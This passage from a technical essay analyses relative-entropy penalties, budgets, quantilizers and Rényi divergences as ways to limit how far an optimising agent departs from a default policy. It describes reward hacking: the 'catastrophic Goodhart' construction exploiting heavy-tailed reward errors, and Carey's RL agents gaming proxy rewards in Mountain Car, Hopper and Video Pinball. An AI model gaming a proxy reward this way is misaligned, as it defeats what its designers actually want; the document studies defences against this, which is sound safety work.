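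In another experiment, 16 rats learned that certain signals predicted certain foods, and separately that certain actions produced those foods. When a signal appeared later, the rats favoured the action that produced the matching food, even when they were full and although the signal made no difference to what the action would produce. In the simulation, the signal raises the default probability of the matching outcome from a third to a half. The outcomes are equal in value to one another whether the rat is hungry or full, so their values don't shift the model away from its default probabilities.

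These results support the idea that habit biases behaviour and that a large enough reward can override it. They are much weaker evidence that relative entropy is the exact form of the cost. Piray and Daw chose the default probabilities by hand, kept β at 1 in nearly every simulation, and compared the pattern of results without fitting rival cost functions to the same data. Any cost that rises as a response becomes less habitual would predict fewer Stroop errors for higher pay. Piray and Daw also acknowledge that the biases would appear without the planning part of the model, and that limits on information capacity could lead to the same penalty.

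A stricter test would use a task in which the model makes a distinctive mistake, such as one that Piray and Daw describe. The first action leads to a state where every choice yields +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second leads to a state with a higher average payoff. The linear equation treats the outcome of the gamble as if the agent could control it. With β = 1, it values the gamble at 9.31 when the true average is zero, so the model chooses the first action, even though the second is better on average. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make more errors in such tasks or take longer to plan. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

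Later studies replace some assumptions with measurements. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* uses the policy that participants learned during training as the default, and defines the cost of a new route as its relative entropy from that policy. This removes one of the free choices in Piray and Daw's simulations, and the study concludes that people take such costs into account when looking for shortcuts. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* tests the mutual-information version by estimating how much people's key presses reveal about the stimuli they saw. Models with a cost on this quantity generally outperformed standard reinforcement-learning models on a score that balances fit against the number of parameters.

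### Does relative entropy measure thinking?

Suppose an agent outputs a string of 20 bits, and its default is uniform over the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible strings. Printing twenty zeros and printing the correct password to a locked computer both have a relative entropy of ln 2²⁰, or 13.9 nats. But the zeros require no search, while finding the password takes about 524,000 guesses on average if the computer reports only whether each guess is right.

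Relative entropy can also be small when an agent does a lot of computation. If an agent answers yes or no and its default is 50/50, the relative entropy is at most 0.693 nats per answer, whether the question is if seven is prime or one that takes a year of computing to answer. A cap on relative entropy therefore limits what an agent does, but not how long it computes beforehand.

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between their information cost and the time or memory a computation needs is unknown. Their theory can still be defended in several ways.

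Ortega and colleagues describe the cost of a decision as proportional to the minimum number of bits needed to specify it. Relative entropy gives a lower bound on the number of draws, but only for blind search. An agent that draws blindly from Q and checks each draw needs at least exp(KL) draws on average. An agent that prints zeros directly makes no draws, and one that receives higher-or-lower hints finds the password in at most 21 guesses.

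The physical bound is sounder, but it covers only the work of writing an answer, not of finding it. Setting 20 random switches to a chosen pattern takes at least 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature, and this minimum is rightly the same whether the pattern is all zeros or the password.

Mutual information gives a third bound. If someone picks the password at random and the agent always types it correctly, the agent must have received at least 13.9 nats of information about it. An agent that prints zeros every time needs none, so mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It still doesn't measure computation, because the agent may have read the password on a note.

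Another defence is that the default can be learned. If an agent often prints zeros, their default probability rises and the penalty for printing them shrinks. Once that probability reaches one half, printing them adds only 0.693 nats. The penalty for typing a password shrinks in the same way if someone types it every morning, which fits the experience that practised actions take little thought. Piray and Daw's model learns its default this way, slightly raising the probability of each transition whenever the agent makes it.

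The default then holds the results of earlier thinking, and the penalty does not include the effort of acquiring them. A cleverly chosen default does not solve this problem. A default that favours strings that short programs can print would give the zeros a low penalty and a random password a high one, but it would also give a low penalty to a string that a short program needed a year to print.

The last defence is that the theory describes only the agent's choices, not the process behind them. On this view the agent behaves as if it were penalised for relative entropy, and β summarises everything that limits its deliberation. In one case β does correspond to a measurable resource. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds. Ortega and Braun show that the resulting choice probabilities match the tilted distribution,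 with 1/β proportional to the time the decision takes.

Without such a link, an as-if model can fit almost anything. Any distribution P that gives positive probability to the same options as Q is optimal for the utility function β log(P/Q) plus a constant. Ortega and colleagues themselves remark that one can always construct an objective that a given policy optimises.

The choice of default allows similar freedom. Suppose a traveller likes the car and the bus equally and uses each half the time. The bus company then adds a second, identical bus. With a uniform default over the three vehicles, the model predicts that the traveller will drive a third of the time. If the two buses share the old bus's default probability, driving stays at a half. Ortega and Braun answer this kind of objection by noting that a new set of options may change both the default and β. This avoids the bad prediction,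 but the model makes a new one only if someone can say in advance how Q and β will change. The Stroop data are informative because the experimenters raised the reward while people's reading habits stayed the same.

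## How much an agent can change within a relative-entropy budget

Suppose an agent may follow any policy whose relative entropy from the reference is at most K nats over the whole run. A cap on each step would not be enough, because small departures add up. The K-nat budget limits how probable the agent can make an event that is rare by default, and how far it can move the average of any quantity. We can calculate both limits exactly.

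### Making a rare event likely

Let an event have probability ε under the reference and p under the agent. If we ignore everything about a run except whether the event happened, the relative entropy can only fall, so

p ln(p/ε) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−ε)) ≤ K.

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the most the agent can achieve. To reach it, the agent multiplies the probability of every run that contains the event by p/ε and scales down the probabilities of all other runs to compensate. An agent that controls only its actions may be unable to do this, and then it achieves less.

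There is no neat formula for the largest p, but Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive a simple bound on it. The sum p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) is never below −ln 2, and the term (1−p) ln(1/(1−ε)) is never negative. Dropping the second and replacing the first by its lowest value leaves p ln(1/ε) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

Statisticians use bounds of this family to show that no test can separate many hypotheses when the data carry too little information.

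Making the event certain takes ln(1/ε) nats. If the event has a default probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats. But with a budget of one nat, about 7% of that, the agent can raise the probability to 9.5%, which is 95,000 times the default. The table compares the exact limit with the simple bound for the same event.

| Budget K (nats) | Highest probability the agent can reach | Simple bound |
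|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 105% |

The simple bound is close for large budgets and poor for small ones, where ln 2 is larger than K. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a version with ln(2−ε) in place of ln 2, which helps when the event is common. For a fair coin and a budget of 0.1 nats, the simple bound on the probability of heads is 114%, so it sets no limit. The ln(2−ε) version gives 72.9%, compared with the exact answer of 72.0%.

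A budget of one nat allows such a large change because it limits the average log ratio between the two distributions, not the largest ratio. In the 9.5% of runs where the event happens, the log ratio is ln 95,100, or 11.46 nats. These runs contribute 0.0951 × 11.46 = 1.09 nats to the average. The remaining runs have a log ratio of −0.10 and contribute −0.09, which brings the total to one nat. If the designer instead capped the ratio itself at e, a log ratio of one nat, the event's probability could rise only from 1 in a million to 2.7 in a million. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) uses a looser cap of this kind, under which no event's probability may exceed γ times its default probability plus a small allowance τ.

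An agent could toss a biased coin before each run, forcing the event on heads and following the default on tails. If heads comes up 7.2% of the time, the relative entropy is at most 0.072 × 13.8, or about one nat. The actual relative entropy is lower because the two kinds of run are mixed together, so the agent can go up to 9.5% without exceeding one nat.

To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 1%, a designer must therefore limit the budget for the whole run to 0.082 nats. Keeping it below one in a thousand requires a limit of 0.0059 nats. Few useful agents could work within this smaller limit, since biasing a single fair coin to land heads 56% of the time already exceeds it.

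Making the event rarer under the default policy lowers the limit only a little, because the limit depends on the event's default probability only through a logarithm. If that probability is one in a trillion, a budget of one nat still lets the agent raise it to 4.3%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an extreme case. They searched for strings of text that a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, would rate highly. Under the language model they used as the reference, the log-probability of their best string was −1,339.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Printing the string every time would take 1,340 nats. Printing it 1% of the time, and otherwise answering as usual, takes about

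0.01 × ( ln 0.01 + 1,339.7 ) = 13.35 nats.

In this case the agent would have little reason to do so. The string scored only about 1.9 points above the average answer, so the average reward would rise by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues note that the agent could gain far more from the same number of nats by favouring ordinary answers with high scores. The budget allowed the agent to print the string, but the small reward for printing it protected the designers here.

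### Moving an average

Many changes are shifts in a quantity, such as profit, temperature or a score, and not single events. For these we need a bound on averages. Take any function f of the outcome, and let Q_f be the reference tilted by exp(f). Writing out the relative entropy of P from Q_f gives

KL(P||Q_f) = KL(P||Q) − E_P[f] + ln E_Q[exp(f)].

The left-hand side is never negative, so

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P||Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)].

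This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and its two sides are equal when P is the tilted distribution. It follows from the same step that made Todorov's Bellman equation linear, but here it limits every agent, including suboptimal ones.

To limit utility, let Ū be the average utility under the reference and set f = λ(U − Ū) for some positive λ. Dividing by λ gives

E_P[U] − Ū ≤ ( K + ln E_Q[exp(λ(U − Ū))] ) / λ.

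Every positive λ gives a valid limit, and the lowest of them is the one to use. If U has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference, the logarithm equals λ²σ²/2. The right-hand side is then K/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, and the limit becomes

E_P[U] − Ū ≤ σ√(2K).

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can therefore raise its average utility by at most √20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations. It can reach this limit by shifting the whole Gaussian, which is the steady push from the continuous-time problem.

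The event bound is a special case. If f is λ when the event happens and zero otherwise, choosing λ = ln(1/ε) makes the average of exp(f) equal to 2 − ε. The formula then gives p ≤ (K + ln(2−ε)) / ln(1/ε), the sharper version of the bound.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applies the same argument to language models. Several experiments had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of relative entropy during training. Mroueh shows that this rate is an upper bound, whatever the training algorithm, for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a Gaussian's. This includes every bounded reward, for which σ is at most half the range. Slightly heavier tails add a term proportional to K to the bound, and Kwa and colleagues prove that there is no bound for truly heavy-tailed rewards.

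Because the shift grows with the square root of the budget, a given increase in the budget has the most effect when the budget is small. A budget of 0.1 nats allows a shift of 0.45 standard deviations, one nat allows 1.41, and going from nine nats to ten adds only 0.23.

The limit applies in both directions and to any quantity, whether or not the agent's utility depends on it. Suppose a town's daily water use under the default policy is Gaussian, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 5. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can shift the mean by at most 22 units, and an agent with 0.1 nats can shift it by at most 2.2. This is the budget's most attractive property for a designer worried about side effects, because the designer doesn't have to list them in advance.

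But the limit scales with how much the quantity varies by default, which has little to do with how important it is. If water use varied by 50 units a day instead of 5, the same 10 nats would allow a change of 220 units. The budget also tightly limits changes to anything that hardly ever varies, even if nobody cares about it.

### Selection and optimisation power

The simplest way to use a budget is to keep only the best fraction q of default outcomes. This takes ln(1/q) nats, which equals the optimisation power of the worst outcome kept. An agent with K nats can therefore guarantee an outcome in the top exp(−K) of the default distribution, but not in any smaller top fraction. With 10 nats, it can guarantee an outcome in about the top 1/22,000.

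An agent can also draw n outcomes from the reference and keep the best. People who work with language models call this best-of-n sampling. To find its relative entropy, replace each outcome by its rank u, the share of default outcomes that are worse. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The relative entropy is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since ln u averages −1/n, the result is

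ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 4.605 − 0.990, or about 3.6 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite. Their example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The agent can at most give the better answer every time, so the relative entropy never exceeds ln 2, however many draws it takes. For n = 10 the true figure is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40, and the gap grows without limit as n rises. The formula is accurate if the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among its n draws, which is usual for long answers and modest n. Mroueh later gave a second proof that also covers continuous outcomes, where the formula can hold exactly.

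With Gaussian utility, best-of-n comes close to the most that any method could achieve with the same relative entropy. The best of 100 draws uses 3.6 nats and averages 2.51 standard deviations above the default average, against a maximum of 2.69. Keeping the top 2.7% of outcomes uses the same relative entropy but averages 2.31. Best-of-n also cannot make rare events as likely as the event bound allows, because it never multiplies the probability of an outcome by more than n. Best-of-100 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, whereas an agent free to use the same 3.6 nats in any way could raise it to 31%.

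*Average* optimisation power also includes luck, which gives default behaviour exactly one nat if outcomes never tie. Tilting the reference towards high ranks raises the average as far as possible. If A is the average optimisation power in nats, the relative entropy this takes is

K = A − 1 − ln A.

One nat of relative entropy can raise average optimisation power from 1 nat to 3.15, and 10 nats can raise it to 13.6. For large budgets, the average can therefore exceed the relative entropy by the 1 nat expected by chance plus a term that grows only logarithmically. A relative-entropy budget limits the optimisation power an agent can achieve on average or guarantee, but single runs can still reach far more improbable outcomes.

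### A budget and a price

Most of the systems described so far penalise the agent by β per nat instead of setting a budget. For any one problem, the two methods lead to the same kind of behaviour because, as Mroueh notes, an agent with a budget also follows a tilted distribution, with the penalty set so that the agent uses up the budget exactly. The two methods differ when the stakes change.

Suppose the agent gains G if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Under a price β, it gives the event the probability

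p = ε exp(G/β) / ( 1 − ε + ε exp(G/β) ).

This probability passes one half when G reaches about β ln(1/ε), the penalty for making the event certain, and it rises steeply around that point. With β = 1 and a default probability of one in a million, the agent brings the event about in 0.015% of runs at a gain of 5, 2.2% at 10, 50% at 13.8 and 99.8% at 20. The relative entropy rises from 0.19 nats at a gain of 10 to almost 13.8 nats at a gain of 20. Designers who tested this agent only on tasks with gains of 5 would see the event about once in 6,700 runs, and could reasonably conclude that the penalty was keeping the agent close to its default.

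A budget has no such threshold. An agent with a budget of one nat causes the event in at most 9.5% of runs, whether the gain is 20 or 20 million. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 multiplies the effective penalty per nat by 1,000 and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. This is a clear advantage for limiting an agent's power over its environment.

A budget has its own drawback, which is that the agent uses all of it even when it has almost nothing to gain. If the event is worth 0.001, an agent with a budget of one nat still raises its probability to 9.5%, while an agent with a penalty of 1 per nat leaves it at about one in a million. A designer could avoid both problems by setting a penalty and a budget together.

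A budget also limits the good an agent can do. Kwa and colleagues prove that when utility has light tails, capping relative entropy also caps average utility. If the one-in-a-million event is a cure for a disease, an agent with a budget of one nat finds it in fewer than one run in ten. If relative entropy is penalised instead of capped, the agent can make ever larger gains as the penalty per nat falls.

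The budget's effect also depends on what it is averaged over. In Mroueh's formulation, the cap applies to the average over all the prompts a language model might receive. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, the model could follow its default policy on 137 of every 138 prompts and use 13.8 nats on the other, enough to make a one-in-a-million answer certain. A separate cap for each prompt would prevent this.

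Kwa and colleagues mention that designers often adjust β during training to hold the relative entropy near a target. The target then works more like a budget than a per-unit penalty, even though the formula still contains β.

### The penalty as protection against a wrong reward

A penalty proportional to relative entropy can also be interpreted without reference to effort or to staying close to the default. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* shows that maximising utility minus this penalty is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent first chooses its distribution P. The adversary then subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the utility of each outcome x, and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with these amounts.

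Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the adversary's penalty into a constraint, which makes the result easier to interpret. The adversary may choose any Δ for which

Σ Q(x) exp( Δ(x)/β ) ≤ 1.

Setting f = Δ/β in the Donsker–Varadhan formula shows that the agent's average loss, E_P[Δ], is then at most β KL(P||Q). The adversary can reach this bound by choosing Δ(x) = β ln( P(x)/Q(x) ). The penalised objective is therefore the agent's average utility under the worst error in its reward function that the constraint allows.

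The antelope's three routes have utilities of 0 for the plain, 1 for the riverbank and 3 for the thicket. With β = 1, the adversary lowers the thicket's utility by 1.82, and to satisfy the constraint it must raise the riverbank's by 0.18 and the plain's by 1.18. All three routes are then worth 1.18, the net value calculated before, so the antelope has no reason to prefer one to another. Spreading its choices is a hedge, because if it always ran into the thicket, the adversary could lower that route's utility by 2.30 and leave the antelope with only 0.70.

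The adversary can lower the reward for a single outcome x by at most β ln(1/Q(x)), so the penalty protects the agent against large reward errors on outcomes that are rare by default and small errors on common ones. We should expect roughly this pattern of errors from a reward model trained on default behaviour, because it was trained on few examples of rare outcomes. This is a sensible reason to penalise departures from the default when the reward comes from such a model.

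Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that crosses a grid to collect a reward of 5 and loses 1 whenever it steps in water. With a high β, the agent could withstand large changes in the rewards, but the value of its penalised objective was lower. With a low β, it took almost the same path every time and could withstand only small changes. They also explained that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, leads to the same policy as a relative-entropy penalty with a uniform reference, but the objective is higher by a constant, β times the logarithm of the number of actions at each step. Treating that higher value as the guarantee can make it seem that the agent is not safe even with the reward it trained on.

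The protection stops at the edge of the adversary's constraint. For an error Δ of any size, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

E_P[U − Δ] ≥ E_P[U] − β KL(P||Q) − β ln E_Q[exp(Δ/β)],

and the last term measures how far the guarantee can fail. Suppose the reward is right everywhere except for one outcome with a default probability of one in a million, which it overrates by D. With β = 1, an overestimate of 10 weakens the guarantee by only 0.02. An overestimate of 20 weakens it by 6.2, and one of 1,000 by 986. The guarantee begins to fail at about β ln(1/ε), the same threshold at which a false gain is large enough for the agent to force the outcome. To cover an error of 1,000, the designer would need a β of about 72, and would have to know in advance that errors could be that large.

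The agent's randomness also helps only if the error is fixed before the agent draws its action. If an adversary could see which route the antelope took and then lower that route's value as far as the constraint allowed, the antelope's guaranteed average would drop from 1.18 to 0.25. A person who adapts to what an agent has just done, such as a fraudster exploiting an automated buyer, is closer to this adversary than to one who must choose the error in advance.

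Finally, the adversary changes only rewards. An agent with a perfect reward function can still do harm if it is wrong about what its actions lead to. Robust control, the study of controllers that work even when the model of the system is inaccurate, handles this problem by using relative entropy differently. Guan and colleagues remark that it uses relative entropy as the radius of uncertainty around a nominal system. The adversary in robust control alters the transition probabilities, as does the opponent imagined by the distrustful agent with a negative β. A penalty on the agent's own departures from the default policy gives no guarantee against such an adversary.

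## Rare extreme outcomes, quantilizers and other divergences

A relative-entropy budget limits how far an agent can raise its average reward only if very high rewards are rare enough under the default policy. Otherwise, even a budget of a thousandth of a nat can let the agent raise the average without limit.

### Errors with heavy tails

Let U be the proxy reward, which the agent is trained on, and V the true reward, which its designers care about. The error is X = U − V. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0 as t grows. Financial returns are an example.

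Kwa and colleagues show how an agent can exploit a heavy tail. The agent picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, leaving the relative odds on each side of the threshold unchanged. Each of these runs is worth more than t, so together they add at least c to the average reward, however high t is. The relative entropy is at most about

(c/t) ln( 1 / Pr(U > t) ),

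where Pr is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, where Pr(U > t) = exp(−t), it would stay at c.

Suppose the default policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its average reward is 1.5. The table shows what the agent achieves with c = 10.

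| Threshold t | Default probability above t | Agent's probability above t | Average reward | Relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 16.5 | 0.0000004 |

With c = 1,000, the average would rise to about 1,500, and a high enough threshold would again make the relative entropy as small as the agent wanted.

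The true reward hardly changes, because the agent behaves as usual in almost every run. If V is Gaussian, 0.0003 nats can move its average by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Nearly all the extra proxy reward is therefore error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that the same thing can happen to a language model, which can reweight complete answers in this way by adjusting the probability of each token.

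E[U] − β KL has no maximum for any finite β, however large, because the agent can gain any amount of expected reward with almost no relative entropy. The tilted distribution doesn't exist either, because the average of exp(U/β) under the reference is infinite.

Training might still not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score well, and think a penalised agent is more likely to raise its reward and its relative entropy together, which could improve the true reward too. They are more pessimistic about a cap on relative entropy. Suppose an agent at its cap already produces occasional answers with enormous errors. It can score higher by making those errors larger, and it can free up the relative entropy this requires by using less of it to improve its ordinary answers. The true reward would then move back towards its value under the default policy.

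### Light tails and what the tests found

The penalty works much better if V and X are independent and both have light tails. The tilting factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the agent shifts the distribution of the true reward V exactly as it would if trained on V alone with the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β approaches zero.

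The errors do waste part of the budget. If V and X are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, an agent with 10 nats raises each by 3.16. With a perfect reward, it would raise V by 4.47.

Whether the error is independent of V matters as much as the tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from that middle range, so the average of V cannot exceed 1 in the limit of selecting for ever higher scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between V and the error explains why true reward fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

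In 2024 they examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short answers written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the written answers looked roughly Gaussian. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to classify, but random tokens represent a language model's output poorly. Their direct search for high-scoring strings found only small gains.

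These results are reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 answers provides little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000, which are the ones that matter here. Both models are also small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Strictly speaking, a model that can produce only finitely many answers has a maximum reward, so its reward distribution cannot have a heavy tail. The construction still works in practice if that maximum is large enough. Clipping the reward to a modest range can rule it out, but causes errors when the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range.

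### Quantilizers

Another way to deal with rare extreme outcomes is to cap how much more likely the agent can make each of them. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base's relative odds. The base might describe what a human would probably do. When q = 1 the agent imitates the base, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the best action the base ever takes.

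Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof of the main property, that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. An action a with base probability D(a) that lies wholly within the top fraction gets probability D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is less than D(a)/q, and actions below the cut-off get zero.

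This also limits harm that the utility function leaves out. Suppose every action has a hidden cost C(a) of zero or more. Then

E_quantilizer[C] ≤ Σ ( D(a)/q ) C(a) = E_base[C] / q.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% therefore has at most 100 times the base's average hidden cost, whichever actions carry that cost.

A quantilizer protects against rare disasters much better than a relative-entropy budget of the same size. With q = 1/e, or 37%, its relative entropy is one nat and it obeys the ratio cap of e from the earlier comparison. It can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 2.7 in a million, whereas an agent limited only by a one-nat budget can raise it to 9.5%. If the disaster causes a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 0.01 under the base policy, at most 0.027 under the quantilizer and up to 951 under the one-nat budget.

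Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best agent for this kind of protection. Suppose the designers know only that the base's average hidden cost is at most k. If the largest factor by which a strategy raises any action's probability is 1/q, its average hidden cost could be k/q, because the whole hidden cost might fall on that action. Among all strategies with the same largest factor, the quantilizer has the highest utility, because it takes probability from the lowest-ranked actions and raises the top ones as far as the factor allows. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* presents this result as the important part of Taylor's work, since staying close to a base policy is already common practice in training language models.

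Quantilizers differ from a relative-entropy penalty because their guarantee allows for much larger errors on rare outcomes. When β = 1, the imaginary adversary behind the penalty can lower the value of a one-in-a-million outcome by at most 13.8. If the base's average hidden cost is 1, the quantilizer's guarantee allows for a hidden cost of a million on the same outcome.

A related method protects agents from faulty sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the observed reward is false in some states, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. It picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. If the share of corrupt states is s, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √s. With 100 corrupt states out of 10,000, the threshold is 0.9. If observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,000 states meet the threshold, and at most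 100 of them are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while an agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward might get nothing.

### Where quantilizers fail

Quantilizers are weakest when used repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires ten consecutive steps, each of which has a base probability of 10% and ranks in the top 10% by utility. The base policy causes the disaster once in 10 billion runs. An agent that applies a 10% quantilizer separately at each step causes it every time, because each step multiplies the disaster's probability by 10. Quantilizing over complete plans would limit the increase to a factor of 10 for the whole run, but would leave the agent far less room to improve on the base policy.

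*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent across decisions, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The ten-step disaster violates that assumption because its steps are harmful only in combination.

MIRI's summary notes that quantilizers also do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. For example, a base might gain a hidden 100 half the time and lose a hidden 100 the other half, for an average of zero. If the utility function ranks the harmful half higher, a 50% quantilizer loses 100 every time. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the hidden part of the reward can only lower the total. Carey extended it to hidden rewards with a known upper limit. If hidden rewards have a lower limit but no upper one, either imitating the base or fully optimising the utility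 function has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If they have neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. In each task, a reinforcement-learning agent gamed the proxy reward. In Mountain Car, it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, where the proxy was forward lean, it fell over instead of hopping. In Video Pinball, it trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, avoided the most severe gaming and achieved a higher true reward than the reinforcement-learning agent on all three tasks.

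However, only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly did better than plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory had instead predicted an improvement in Video Pinball, the only task where its guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents had only samples from the base distribution, so they could only approximate a true quantilizer. The tests therefore support quantilizers as safer than unrestricted optimisation, but not as a reliable improvement on copying people.

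Choosing q is difficult too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. Suppose the true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy overrates one outcome in a thousand by 100. The average true reward is 1.74 for a 10% quantilizer, 2.43 at 1% and 1.68 at 0.2%. At 0.1%, the agent selects only overrated outcomes, and the average drops to zero. The average proxy reward keeps rising as q falls, so a designer who saw only the proxy would have no warning.

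Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, and an agent chooses at random among outcomes scoring above a threshold, its average true reward approaches the default average as the threshold rises. Quantilizers therefore don't solve the heavy-tail problem for small q. They do limit how much worse than the default the agent can get, but that limit also loosens as q falls.

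One commenter in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* suggests calculating the best percentile from the distributions of true reward and error, but warns that the result can be very sensitive to mistakes about the error distribution. The same discussion considers excluding the very top of the ranking. This would help if the disasters all score in the top 0.01% and the task needs only a result in the top 1%, as stacking blocks might, but harder tasks may need the excluded outcomes.

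Quantilizers that can build other agents pose a further problem, because an agent that seeks only a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI's summary argues that a quantilizer would usually avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is bizarre under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* is less confident and doubts that quantilizers "tile", that is, reliably build successors that work as they do.

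*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. An agent can approximate one by drawing many samples from the base and choosing at random among the best, but this takes a lot of computation when q is small. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one participant says how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

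### Between the average and the maximum

Relative entropy averages the log ratio between P and Q, while a quantilizer caps the largest ratio. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that connect the two. For an order α other than 1, the standard definition is

D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α−1)) ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the relative entropy as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows without limit. For a fixed P and Q it never falls as α rises, so the same cap is at least as strict at a higher order. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, because every outcome it keeps has the same ratio.

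At order 2 the divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P||Q) = E_P[ P(x)/Q(x) − 1 ].

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. An outcome that has become 1,000 times as likely counts for 6.9 in the relative entropy and 999 in χ². The table shows how far an agent can raise the probability of a rare event when each divergence is capped at one nat.

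| Order α | Quantity capped at one nat | Event with default probability of 1 in a million | Event with default probability of 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relative entropy | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 | ln(1 + χ²) | 0.13% | 1.3 in a million |
| Infinite | Log of the largest ratio | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a trillion |

Making the event a million times rarer hardly affects the limit at order 1, but it lowers the limit a thousandfold at order 2 and a millionfold for the ratio cap.

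A χ² cap also blocks the heavy-tail construction in the example above. When the agent raises the threshold from 1,000 to a million, its relative entropy falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but χ² rises from 100,000 to 100 million. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] ≤ σ √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of U under the reference. This holds for any reward with a finite standard deviation, while the corresponding limit for relative entropy requires light tails. If the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, even a χ² cap can fail. A ratio cap requires only that the average size of the reward is finite.

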